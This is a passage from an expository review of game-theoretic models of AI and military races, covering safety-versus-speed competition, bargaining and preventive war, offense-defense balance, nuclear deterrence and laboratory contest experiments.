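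A worse disaster can speed up Tan's race if each state trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.85 and its rival's at 0.80. With D = 500, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 25, which is more than the deployment cost of 10. The state would deploy even if the technology had no other value. Tan links this reasoning to laboratory leaders who cite their own concern for safety to justify competing at the frontier.

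### Laggards, safer technology and more competitors

Reducing the gap between winning and losing has a more consistent effect than most other changes in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) assigns a payoff of 0 to the winner, −e to the loser, and −1 to both states if there is a disaster, with e between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to each payoff turns e into η. The states in this model learn more about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

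The race can have several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues focus on the one with the lowest risk of disaster. In that equilibrium, higher enmity never reduces the risk. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of success, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand, so helping it catch up makes the race safer. If enmity is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and helping it do so makes the race more dangerous.

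Safer technology can also raise the overall risk. In one example with e = 0.3, when one state is ahead, neither deploys anything if the most powerful versions have more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements then reduce it.

The same thing can happen in the model of Roussel and colleagues. With W = 1, C = 2 and σ = 0.1, two equal states can sustain a pause if racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. If the risk is only 5%, and the gain in performance is correspondingly smaller, racing becomes the only stable outcome, so the chance of disaster rises from zero under the pause to 5%.

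More competitors can also make a race more dangerous, even when the prize and m stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. In a UChicago Harris (2026) summary, Dziuda reasons, much as Tan does, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

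In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that adding a laboratory does not by itself add danger if all of them work at the same pace. If each new laboratory does bring its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Narrowing the gap or adding noise

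Sharing the benefits of AI narrows the gap between winner and loser by transferring value from one to the other. How much sharing is enough depends on the model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% roughly halves the cost of disaster at which a joint pause becomes stable. More sharing is needed in Tan's discussion of windfall clauses, which are agreements to redistribute profits from advanced AI. In the example with D = 500, promising the follower a quarter of the value raises the threshold for deployment only from 12.5 to 25. To stop states from deploying at an expected loss, the follower's share would have to be about 48%, almost an equal split.

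Governments could also make an unsafe victory less valuable to the winner. Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before deployment. If the leader in the same example forfeited 100 when its system proved unsafe, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 37.5. Full protection would require a deposit of twice the disaster's cost. Nobody could pay that for a global disaster, but smaller deposits still help. Stafford and colleagues suggest international institutions that build trust between rivals, which could make each fear the other's victory less.

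Publishing research works differently, because in Gan's model no laboratory could get ahead, however valuable the prize, if every laboratory immediately published all its findings about capabilities. Each would then choose the slow pace that suits the industry as a whole. In the main case, that pace takes 69 months and carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

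Some safety measures change neither the gap nor decisiveness. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. If audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by also moving more computing power into research.

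Adding noise means making the outcome depend less on speed or effort. In a commercial race, rules that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model would do this, because arriving first would no longer guarantee market leadership. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would be 12% if a lottery decided which laboratory won the prize, even if the prize were as large as before.

Noise reduces the chance of disaster less reliably when one side is far ahead, because it gives the laggard a reason to gamble. In the example with a lead of 0.3, doubling the noise made disaster more likely, and lower decisiveness can also do so in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when the lead is large. A smaller winner's advantage cannot make disaster more likely in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because it lowers every threshold for pausing.

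Noise also doesn't make losing less harmful. If a state expects the winner to dominate it, losing through bad luck is just as bad as losing for any other reason. Benefit sharing would improve the losing state's position, but only if that state believes the winner will still honor the agreement once the winner has the power to break it.

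## Can rivals strike a deal when small gains shift the odds of war?

A promise to share the benefits of AI is one kind of bargain between rivals. Whether rivals can make and keep bargains also determines whether they fight. To predict war, a model has to compare fighting with a settlement. A model in which rivals only divide their effort can't do this, because it includes no decision to attack and no alternative to the contest.

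Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and state A would win with probability 0.6. A can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. This range is 20 wide whatever A's chance of winning, because the war would cost 20 in total. If A has 10% more forces than B, raising decisiveness from m = 1 to m = 20 moves the range from 42–62 to 77–97, which gives B, the weaker side, worse terms but leaves as much room for a deal.

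Costly wars therefore need another explanation, such as a mistake about who is stronger. If each side believes it has 10% more forces than the other, each will demand too much. With the costs above, no settlement satisfies both once m exceeds about 4.3, because a small error about forces then becomes a large error about the odds of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that two sides might go to war because each believes its chances are good.

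Powell argues that mistakes of this kind don't explain some wars well. Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims in 1938. By the summer of 1939 it was much surer, and it went to war because it had concluded that no concession would satisfy him. Fighting that starts as uncertainty clears up suggests a commitment problem, in which the states don't trust each other to keep a bargain.

### Dividing the sources of power

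Rivals find it especially hard to commit to a deal when the thing they are disputing is a source of strength. In Fearon's 1996 model, for example, state 1's share of the territory, x, sets its probability p(x) of winning a war against state 2. In each period state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. If they fight, each side's odds of winning depend on the shares held before the new demand, and the winner keeps all the territory from then on. If state 2 accepts, the new division sets the odds for the next period.

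State 1 demands as much as it can without provoking a war. If x′ is its new share and war costs are small enough to ignore, state 2 is just willing to accept when

(1 − δ)x′ + δp(x′) = p(x)

Both states put weight δ, a number between 0 and 1, on the future and weight 1 − δ on the current period. The left side is what state 2 loses by giving up x′ for one period and then fighting at the new odds. The right side is what it expects to lose by fighting now.

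In the ratio form, with territory in place of effort, p(x) = x^m / (x^m + (1 − x)^m). Its slope at an even division is m, so a state whose share is above one half by a small amount d wins with probability of about 1/2 + md. Putting this into the condition gives the next period's lead:

d′ = d × m / (1 − δ + δm)

The fraction is greater than 1 when m is above 1 and less than 1 when m is below 1. So for states that care only about their average gain, a small lead grows with each concession when m is above 1. When m is below 1, leads shrink and an even balance is stable.

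A state with 55% of the territory would win a war 53% of the time at m = 0.5. Its rival holds 45% but would win 47% of the time, so it has something to gain by threatening war. At m = 3, the larger state would win 65% of the time, so it is the one that could gain by threatening war.

The table tracks state 1's share when δ = 0.5 and a war would cost each state 4% of what all the territory yields in one period.

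| Round | m = 0.5, starting at 70% | m = 3, starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 58% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 59% | 75% |
| 4 | 57% | 94% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% |

In the first case, the larger state gives up land until it holds 54%. It keeps slightly more than half because it makes the offers and its rival would suffer losses in a war. In the second, the smaller state disappears in five rounds. Land changes hands more slowly when the states are more patient (higher δ). At m = 3, a small lead grows by 50% in each round when δ is 0.5, but by only 7% when δ is 0.9.

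### Elimination without war

No war occurs in either case. Fearon finds that high decisiveness makes the weaker state less able to stand firm, even though each concession badly damages its future position. State 2 can't credibly threaten war over a small enough slice of territory, and when m is high, each slice it gives up leaves it less able to refuse the next. Hirshleifer also concluded that high decisiveness leads to dominance by one side, but his argument depends on how the sides arm.

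The direction of these changes doesn't depend on who makes the offers. Fearon proves that when war costs are low or states are very patient, any peaceful sequence of steps in one direction leads to an even split if p(x) is flat around the middle. If p(x) is steep there, such a sequence leads to the near or complete elimination of the weaker side, unless the two sides start exactly even.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) argues that the prediction of peace requires both states to value the future equally and can fail when there are more than two states. An AI rivalry may not meet either condition, because governments and companies plan over different periods and there are several of each.

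High war costs can also stop the process. In the ratio form, a state's chance of winning everything never exceeds its current share by more than 50 percentage points. So whatever m is, a state would rather keep what it has than fight if a war would cost it more than half the long-run value of everything in dispute. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than that. A small lead in AI would then not make an attack worthwhile, and how the states divided the gains would depend on who could make demands and who needed the other's consent.

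### How a jump in the odds brings war back

Fearon's peaceful outcome requires that state 1 can always find a demand small enough for state 2 to accept. This fails if some small gain causes a sudden jump in the odds.

Suppose state 1 holds half the territory but has a better army and would win a war 60% of the time. Each side would lose 5% of the total long-run value by fighting, so out of 100, war is worth 55 to state 1 and 35 to state 2. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war. But just beyond the current border are hills from which state 1 would win 90% of the time. Once it held them, war would be worth only 5 to state 2, and state 1 could demand 95. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, giving up the hills is worth less than 10 to state 2, so it fights now, which is worth 35.

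State 1 would gain if it could promise to stop at 60, but it cannot bind itself, and both sides know it would use the hills to demand more. With these numbers, even a rise in state 1's chances of winning from 60% to 62% is enough to cause a war.

Any finite value of m gives a smooth curve, however steep, but stakes that come in large pieces have the same effect as a jump in the curve. In the table's m = 3 case, state 1's first demand raised its share from 55% to 58%. If land could change hands only in blocks of 5%, state 2 would fight rather than give up the first block, and state 1 would fight rather than go without it.

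Fearon finds that when the stakes come in blocks and states are patient, rough balances and extreme imbalances are both peaceful, while moderate imbalances lead to war. This holds whether decisiveness is high or low, but the larger state presses its demands when decisiveness is high and the smaller state does when it is low.

Powell objects that an indivisible prize doesn't by itself rule out a bargain. Two states that both want an island could draw lots for it, with chances that match their odds of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw could still attack. He therefore treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem, and traces the war in Fearon's model to the same cause as preventive war, a large and rapid shift in power.

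### Power that grows without a concession

In Fearon's model, territory changes hands only if the side that holds it gives it up. But AI capability that helps to build further capability can grow inside the leader's own laboratories, without the rival's consent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe how a small American lead might compound into a much larger one. A rival that expects this can't prevent it by refusing a concession, so it has to catch up, accept its decline or attack.

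Chadefaux works out when a declining state prefers to attack. There are two periods, and the rising state wins a war with probability p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second. At best, peace gives the declining state the whole territory now and whatever its weaker position secures later. If both periods count equally, the declining state still prefers to attack when p₂ is more than twice p₁. For example, if the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.7, fighting now brings the declining state an average of 0.7 in each period, or 1.4 in total, while peace brings at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The cost of war does not change this comparison, because the rising state will later offer only as much as its rival could get by fighting.

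Whether a given shift in forces is large enough to cause a war depends on m. Suppose a state's forces grow from 80% of its rival's to 125%. At m = 1, the state's chance of winning rises from 44% to 56%, and a deal is possible. At m = 5, it rises from 25% to 75%, and the rival attacks. The rival switches from dealing to attacking at an m of about 3.1. If the new balance would last longer than the old one, a smaller shift is enough to cause a war.

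So a steep contest can lead to peaceful absorption when power shifts in small steps, and to war when it shifts in one large step. For AI, how quickly a lead grows may therefore matter as much as how decisive it is.

Chadefaux also proposes that states avoid war by bargaining over power itself. In his model, war never happens if states can trade the resources that determine their strength, however large the coming shift. In the example with m = 5, the rising state could prevent an attack by holding its forces to about 99% of its rival's. States have made such deals. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis by negotiating over the missiles, and India and Pakistan pulled troops back from their border in 2002.

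A deal is harder to strike over dual-use computing power, because a state that gives it up also gives up income. Chadefaux's basic result assumes that a state can give up military strength without losing income. He also expects third parties and domestic politics to make such deals harder.

### Would anyone attack an AI project?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is also a case for attacking whoever is ahead. If the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals should regard the project as a threat to their survival. They might try a limited strike on data centers or chip factories and hope it would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman see three exceptions: rivals may not grasp what is at stake, may not know about the project, or may think they can win the race themselves.

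Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep up. The advantage from such a leap would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence.

Two chapters of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether this is likely. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, thinks the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike first, even with incomplete information. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, and Brundage doubts that AI will allow as much time.

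In the other chapter, Fearon doubts that AI will produce such a leap against a nuclear-armed state. The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation nobody could test beforehand. A rival that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs in. His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

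In terms of Fearon's earlier model, nuclear weapons flatten p(x), since even a state far behind in AI remains almost impossible to conquer. If Fearon is right, the laggard has less reason to attack and the leader has less to gain from racing. But his argument concerns what AI could actually do, while Brundage worries about what frightened governments might believe. In a footnote to the 1996 paper, Fearon mentions that people may not think in smooth probabilities. They may feel they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they conceded any more. A government that saw superintelligence as a point of no return might act as if the odds jumped there, even if they rose gradually.

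*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects, on practical grounds, the idea that threats of sabotage could deter AI projects. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable, and that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. It still argues that states might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, since the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

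Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts of the kind that could cause preventive war "exceedingly rare". Their rarity in the past also gives some reassurance, but the people who expect AI to cause a war expect it to produce exactly this kind of shift, so the historical record is weak evidence about whether they are right.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival's. The revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

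The bargaining models suggest one reason for this difference. Suppose that war would cost the attacker 60 out of a stake of 100. A laggard that expects its chance of winning to fall from 50% to 10% would lose 10 on average by fighting now, so it is better off giving in. A monopolist that expects the same 40-point fall, from 90% to 50%, would gain 30 on average by fighting now, because it starts with a better chance of winning.

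### Can a leader promise restraint?

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could lower the risk of attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Like a promise to share the benefits of AI, this commitment would have to hold after power shifted. In the example of the hills, state 1 could take 95 instead of the promised 60, so a penalty would have to exceed 35 to restrain it. A rival might also trust the current government but fear its successor, or fear that power would change the current leaders' aims.

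A government can't prove its good intentions by spending money. One that planned to dominate its rivals would have at least as much reason as a restrained one to avoid being attacked first, so it would spend the same amount and wait. Public promises work a little better, since breaking them damages a country's reputation. But a state that could dominate the world might not care much about its reputation, and voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary.

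Patell and Guest see more potential in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

A more ambitious option is to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. Rivals would also have to confirm that known systems couldn't help with aggression, that nobody had retrained them, and that no secret system existed. Even a system that refused might contribute to ordinary research that later led to weapons.

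Restraint is easier if rivals are unsure that the danger is real. An adversary might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it to destroy other states. If the adversary gave each of these a 50% chance and treated them as independent, it would put the overall danger at 12.5%. An American promise of restraint that lowered only the last probability, from 50% to 25%, would halve the total to about 6%. That might be enough to make war look worse than waiting, even if the adversary never fully trusted the promise. Patell and Guest add that the promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

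## What happens to arming and war when attackers have the advantage?

A state that can't trust its rival's promises can still arm until its rival would not gain by attacking. How much it must arm depends on the attacker's advantage, φ, a weight that raises the attacker's odds of winning. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. States can use arms to deter or conquer, and arms also influence how they settle other disputes. Both states would gain by limiting their arms together, but if they go too low, one of them will prefer to attack. Fearon calls this lower limit on arms the "war constraint".

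### The price of deterrence

If an attacker has arms A and a defender has arms D, their chances of winning are

Attacker: φA / (φA + D)

Defender: D / (φA + D)

This is the ratio form with an attacker's weight and a decisiveness of 1. Fearon and the researchers who extended the model write the attacker's advantage as m, which is φ here and is unrelated to the decisiveness exponent.

An example shows how the constraint works. Each state has resources of 1 in every period, and the next period counts half as much as the current one, so a steady income is worth twice its amount in one period. In peace, each state spends a on arms and gets half of some disputed issues worth 0.5 per period. Its payoff is

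Peace: 2 × (1 − a + 0.25) = 2.5 − 2a

War happens once. The loser gets nothing afterward, while the winner takes the disputed issues and the rival's territory and never needs to arm again. If the winner values ruling that territory at 0.5 per period, and the war costs it 0.25 per period, victory is worth 2 in total. An attacker that spends b on arms and wins with probability p can expect

Attack: 1 − b + 2p

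The attacker pays for its arms once, but a peaceful state pays in every period. If its rival has arms of a, an attacker with twice as many spends 2a, the same as a state that maintains arms of a forever. Attacking is then better than peace if the chance of winning is above 75%. The attacker's odds of winning are 2φ to 1, so its chance is above 75% when φ is above 1.5. In that case no level of arms can keep the peace, because extra arms raise the cost of peace and the cost of an attack by the same amount.

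At lower values of φ, peace is possible, but the arms it requires rise with φ. Each state must devote 1.3% of its resources to arms at φ = 1/3, 5.6% at φ = 1 and 19% at φ = 1.5. The required arms also rise with the value the winner places on controlling the rival's territory. At φ = 1, increasing that value from 0.5 to 0.6 raises them from 5.6% to 9%. At 0.75 they reach 25%, and above that peace is impossible.

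Fearon emphasizes that arms bought for deterrence make peace less attractive. The rival, which is paying for its own arms, then has more reason to gamble on a war that would end the expense, so deterring it takes still more arms. In his account, states can end up with large armies without misunderstanding each other. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states that only want to keep what they have still arm themselves because they are unsure of each other's aims.

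Fearon's formula fixes the decisiveness exponent m at 1, but a higher m also increases the arms needed to keep peace. If m rises to 1.5 in the example, with φ still at 1, the arms needed rise from 5.6% to 19%. Above an m of about 1.6, peace fails at any level of arms, because an attacker with twice the defender's forces again wins more than 75% of the time.

### What follows when deterrence fails

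Trager, R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe extended Fearon's model to compare the costs of peace with the costs of war. In the first of their three versions, both states' arms are fixed at the same level, and the states choose only whether to attack. Their choice depends on φ and on whether a state would gain by attacking a rival that stays passive.

| | Attacking a passive rival doesn't pay | Attacking a passive rival pays |
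|---|---|---|
| Defenders have the advantage (φ below 1) | Stable deterrence: neither attacks | "Rope-a-dope": one attacks, and the other prefers to defend |
| Attackers have the advantage (φ above 1) | Security dilemma: both hold back, or both attack | Offensive war: both attack |

"Rope-a-dope" was Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting an opponent tire himself out with punches. Trager and colleagues see the same idea in the German plan for Verdun in 1916, which was to threaten the city, take the high ground around it and let French troops exhaust themselves in counterattacks. Unless the losses from war would outweigh even a certain victory, peace is the only equilibrium when φ is low enough, and war is the only equilibrium when φ is high enough.

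In the second version, the states also choose how much to arm. The table shows each state's average payoff in the example above under this version.

| Attacker's advantage φ | Outcome | Share of resources in arms | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Peace | 1.3% | 2.47 |
| 1 | Peace | 5.6% | 2.39 |
| 1.5 | Peace | 19% | 2.13 |
| 2 | War | 44% | 1.56 |
| 3 | War | 37.5% | 1.63 |
| 10 | War | 17% | 1.83 |

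Trager and colleagues argue for this U-shape. States do best when defenders have a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. As φ rises, states must spend more to keep the peace, until peace collapses. Once they are fighting, further increases in φ help them, because each spends less on its army.

The third version makes the cost of war depend on φ. War is now a series of military operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in a stalemate that leads to another. Trager and colleagues set the chance of stalemate at 1/(1 + φ), so the expected number of operations is (1 + φ)/φ. That is 4 at φ = 1/3, 2 at φ = 1 and 1.3 at φ = 3. If every operation costs the same, the expected cost of a war falls as attackers gain the advantage. The U-shape then appears even among very patient states, which put all their resources into arms when war comes. Trager and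 colleagues follow Jervis and others in assuming that offense shortens wars, and the model does not explain why it should.

### Why arming for war peaks at neutrality

The wartime figures in the table follow from the arming formula of the three-parameter model. At equal forces, the return to arms is proportional to

mφ / (1 + φ)²

This return is 0.25m at φ = 1, 0.19m at φ = 3 and 0.08m at φ = 10. It is also 0.19m at φ = 1/3, because the formula treats an advantage for defenders the same way. When one role has a large advantage, the outcome depends mostly on who attacked, and a somewhat bigger army seldom changes it. Trager and colleagues set m to 1 and multiply the return by the value of victory, which is 2 in the example, to find what each state spends.

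In war, m and φ can have opposite effects on arming. A technology that raised φ from 1 to 3 and also raised m by a third would leave arming unchanged. Each state would now have a strong motive to strike first, but an observer who looked only at military budgets might miss the change. In peace, raising either parameter increases the arms needed for deterrence. An increase in φ can therefore lead to larger or smaller armies, depending on whether the states still expect to avoid war.

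The peak also requires that states not spend all their resources on arms in wartime. If the next period in the example counted 90% as much as the current one, instead of half as much, victory would be worth 16 instead of 2. Both states would then spend everything they had on arms for φ between 1 and about 14, so arming would have a long plateau instead of a peak.

Trager and colleagues compare Napoleon's campaigns as evidence that an offensive advantage makes wars smaller. In central Europe, where roads were good and armies could live off the land, Napoleon attacked at once with the troops he had. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and Prussia in 1806 with 160,000, and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, which favored the defender, and he spent half of 1812 preparing an army of 685,000. The contrast fits the model, but Napoleon would have needed a bigger army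 against Russia anyway, because Russia brought 428,000 troops into action that year. By 1812 he could also draw on more allies.

### The traditional view

The U-shape departs from a view that the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, a paper Fearon presented in 1995, summarizes that view as holding that anything that makes attack easier and more effective tends to intensify competition for security and make war more likely. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, develops this into ten ways easy conquest leads to war. Some involve the temptation to attack when aggression is easier and succeeds more often, and others involve fear. States with borders they can't easily defend want wider ones, keep more secrets, and break agreements sooner because they gain more by cheating.

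Van Evera also expects faster arms races when offense is strong. This is largely consistent with the arming peak once peacetime and wartime arms are considered separately. In Fearon's model, peacetime arms rise with φ, and wartime arms fall as φ rises only when φ is above 1. Van Evera thinks it is "almost never easier to conquer than to defend", and by offense dominance he means only that conquest is easier than usual. In the model, φ has then risen but remains below 1, where a higher φ increases arming in both peace and war.

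If he is right, φ may hardly ever have been in the range where welfare improves. In the second version of the model, welfare keeps falling until φ reaches 1, even in war. In the third version, shorter wars might outweigh the extra arms when φ is below 1, but Trager and colleagues find that this depends on the other values.

Van Evera's argument that easier conquest makes surprise attacks much more rewarding depends on decisiveness as well as on φ. It holds only if small advantages in force greatly improve the chance of winning. He considers a surprise attack that turns a state's 1:2 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage. He says this matters little if an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to conquer, but "means everything" if it needs only 1.5:1. Suppose the required ratio is the one that gives an attacker an even chance. At m = 5, the surprise attack raises the state's chance of conquest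 from almost nothing to 12% if the required ratio is 3:1, and from under 1% to 81% if it is 1.5:1. At m = 1, the increases are 26 and 32 percentage points, so the required ratio makes little difference.

Fearon objected in the 1995 paper that easy conquest could make states more careful, since war would carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers who reasoned that way. In the model of Trager and colleagues, one state's caution doesn't help when φ is high, because a state that holds back only becomes the defender.

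### Can anyone measure the balance?

Scholars disagree on how to define the offense-defense balance. Trager and colleagues list definitions based on the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the relative cost of the two sides' forces. Some scholars count only technology, while others add geography and nationalism. They also disagree about whether the balance applies to single campaigns or whole wars, and whether it is the same for all states at a given time.

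Trager and colleagues define the balance between attack and defense as everything that affects an attacker's chances except the quantity of arms, and they define it separately for each pair of states. They argue that for centuries it favored attackers more between France and Germany than between France and Britain, because of the English Channel. This broad definition fits the symbol φ well, but it is hard to apply before a war. Even a single tactic can either help or hurt the attacker. The Mongols threatened to massacre anyone who resisted, which helped them whenever defenders gave up. But when the Mongol ruler Hulagu Khan sent such a threat to the Mamluks of Egypt, their sultan told his troops that they would either win or die horribly, and they destroyed the Mongol force at Ain Jalut in 1260.

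Fearon proposed in 1995 that researchers judge the offense-defense balance by how wars between roughly equal opponents unfold. Short, decisive wars indicate that offense dominates, and long contests of attrition indicate that defense does. Researchers can observe these outcomes, but this definition rules out one test of the U-shape. Finding that wars are short when offense dominates is no evidence for the theory, because short wars are part of how offense dominance is defined. A short war between equals could also reflect luck, or one side's greater skill in both attack and defense.

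Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance may also change with the amount both sides invest. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it can shift during a war. In 1915 every Allied offensive on the Western Front failed with heavy losses, but by 1918 both sides had found ways to advance. Trager and colleagues nonetheless treat φ as fixed to keep the model solvable.

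### Is a quick war ever better than an armed peace?

Beyond the U-shape, Trager and colleagues argue that a large shift toward offense can leave states better off than before, by replacing an expensive peace with a decisive war after which nobody needs to arm. In the example, replacing peace with war never leaves states better off, because even the most expensive peace is worth 2.13 to each state. The best possible war, in which attackers always win and armies cost almost nothing, is worth 2 on average.

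Their payoffs imply a general condition. War can be the better outcome only if

2a > c + δ(1 − μ)

where a is the share of resources that peace requires in arms, c is the cost of war per period, δ is the weight on the next period, and μ is the value of the conquered territory to the winner. The last term is what conquest wastes, since the loser's resources are worth less to the winner than they were to the loser. A draft of their paper gives an example with c = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5 in which war is supposed to be better, but the calculation is wrong. With those values peace would have to require arms of more than 47.5%, and it never needs more than about 27%.

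The claim can still be true if the losses from fighting are small and the winner values the conquered land almost as much as its own. If c is 0.05 and μ is 0.9 in the earlier example, raising φ from 0.5 to 10 increases the average payoff from 2.12 to 2.17. Even then, "welfare" means the states' payoffs, so the people of the defeated state count only through the value of their territory to the winner.

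The historical cases are the unifications of China and Japan. In China, siege engines made fortifications vulnerable, and the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years, ending in 221 BC. In Japan, larger permanent armies and siege cannons helped end more than a century of war between local lords. Trager and colleagues credit both conquests with bringing peace and prosperity, though the Qin dynasty collapsed in civil war within about 15 years. In Japan, unification left Toyotomi Hideyoshi with an enormous army and no domestic enemies. In 1592 he sent the army into Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Van Evera instead cites China's Warring States period as evidence that easy conquest causes war. The two accounts are compatible because a technology can cause many wars before one of them leaves a single winner.

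Losers often survive decisive campaigns, contrary to the model. Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805 and was fighting Austria again in 1809. If other powers also remain, the winner must keep arming against them. Suppose the winner in the first example still had to spend 20% of its resources on arms. Victory would then be worth 1.8 instead of 2, and peace would be possible up to φ = 2.5 instead of 1.5. The assumption that one war ends all rivalry therefore makes war more attractive in the model than it would be among several AI powers.

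### Nuclear-armed rivals

Nuclear weapons challenge the model's assumptions more directly, since a state that is losing can still destroy much of the winner. Trager and colleagues allow for this with the Pyrrhic victory condition. If war is so costly that a state would prefer peace to an attack certain to succeed, it has no reason to attack, whatever φ is. In the first example, the condition holds once the cost to the winner exceeds 0.5 per period, or half its original resources. They suggest that it may now hold for much of the world, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and many others are under a nuclear power's protection. They call this good news in case AI-enabled weapons or cyberweapons strengthen offense.

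The third version is less reassuring because the cost of war falls as φ rises. If each operation costs the winner 0.4 per period, the expected total cost is above 0.5 only while φ is below 4. With a larger attacker's advantage, an attack could again be worthwhile. For nuclear powers, it would still require a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. AI that improved tanks or drones without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate would not make an attack worthwhile. If retaliation is secure, the U-shape does not apply, and a stronger offense does not reduce losses by shortening wars because no wars occur.

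Nuclear powers make war costly by maintaining weapons that can survive an attack, but in the Pyrrhic case the model treats this cost as given and implies that states protected by it need no arms. Trager and colleagues warn against concluding that more destructive weapons are always better, since their model leaves out accidental war, harm to other countries, and attacks on states that are still building their first bombs.

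They add that states could gain the benefits of unification without a war by forming a federation, and that a larger state is more dangerous if a bad regime takes control of it. They still conclude that a strong defensive advantage is best, and they urge caution because governments have often overestimated offense. Japan in 1592, Austria-Hungary in 1914, Germany in 1941 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories and got long wars. Van Evera also thinks that leaders imagine offense dominance more often than it exists, and that the belief alone creates the same dangers. In the third version of the model, a government that believes φ is 3 expects a war of 1.3 operations. If φ is actually 1/3, it should expect 4 operations and three times the cost.

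## What do experiments and battle records show?

Leaders who expect a quick victory are guessing at quantities that the models take as given. Researchers can test the models in a laboratory, where they set the prize and the decisiveness m and observe how much people spend. They can also try to estimate m from who won past battles. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) note in *Experimental Research on Contests* that often only the outcome of a war or patent race is visible, which is why so much of the evidence on spending comes from laboratories.

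### Changing the prize and the rule separately

In *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta compared three kinds of contest. In one, the best performer takes the whole prize. In another, a lottery picks a single winner, with each player's chance proportional to performance. In the third, the players divide the prize in proportion to performance.

The lottery and the divided prize use the same formula, with m = 1, and differ only in whether one player wins the whole prize or the players share it. In theory, players who care only about their average gain put the same effort into both. In an earlier version of the paper, Sheremeta, Masters and Cason (2012) report that subjects put more effort into the lottery and received lower and more unequal payoffs. The payoffs were lower because of the extra effort, since the prize was fixed. Some of the inequality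 comes from the lottery's rule, which gives one player everything even when all perform equally well.

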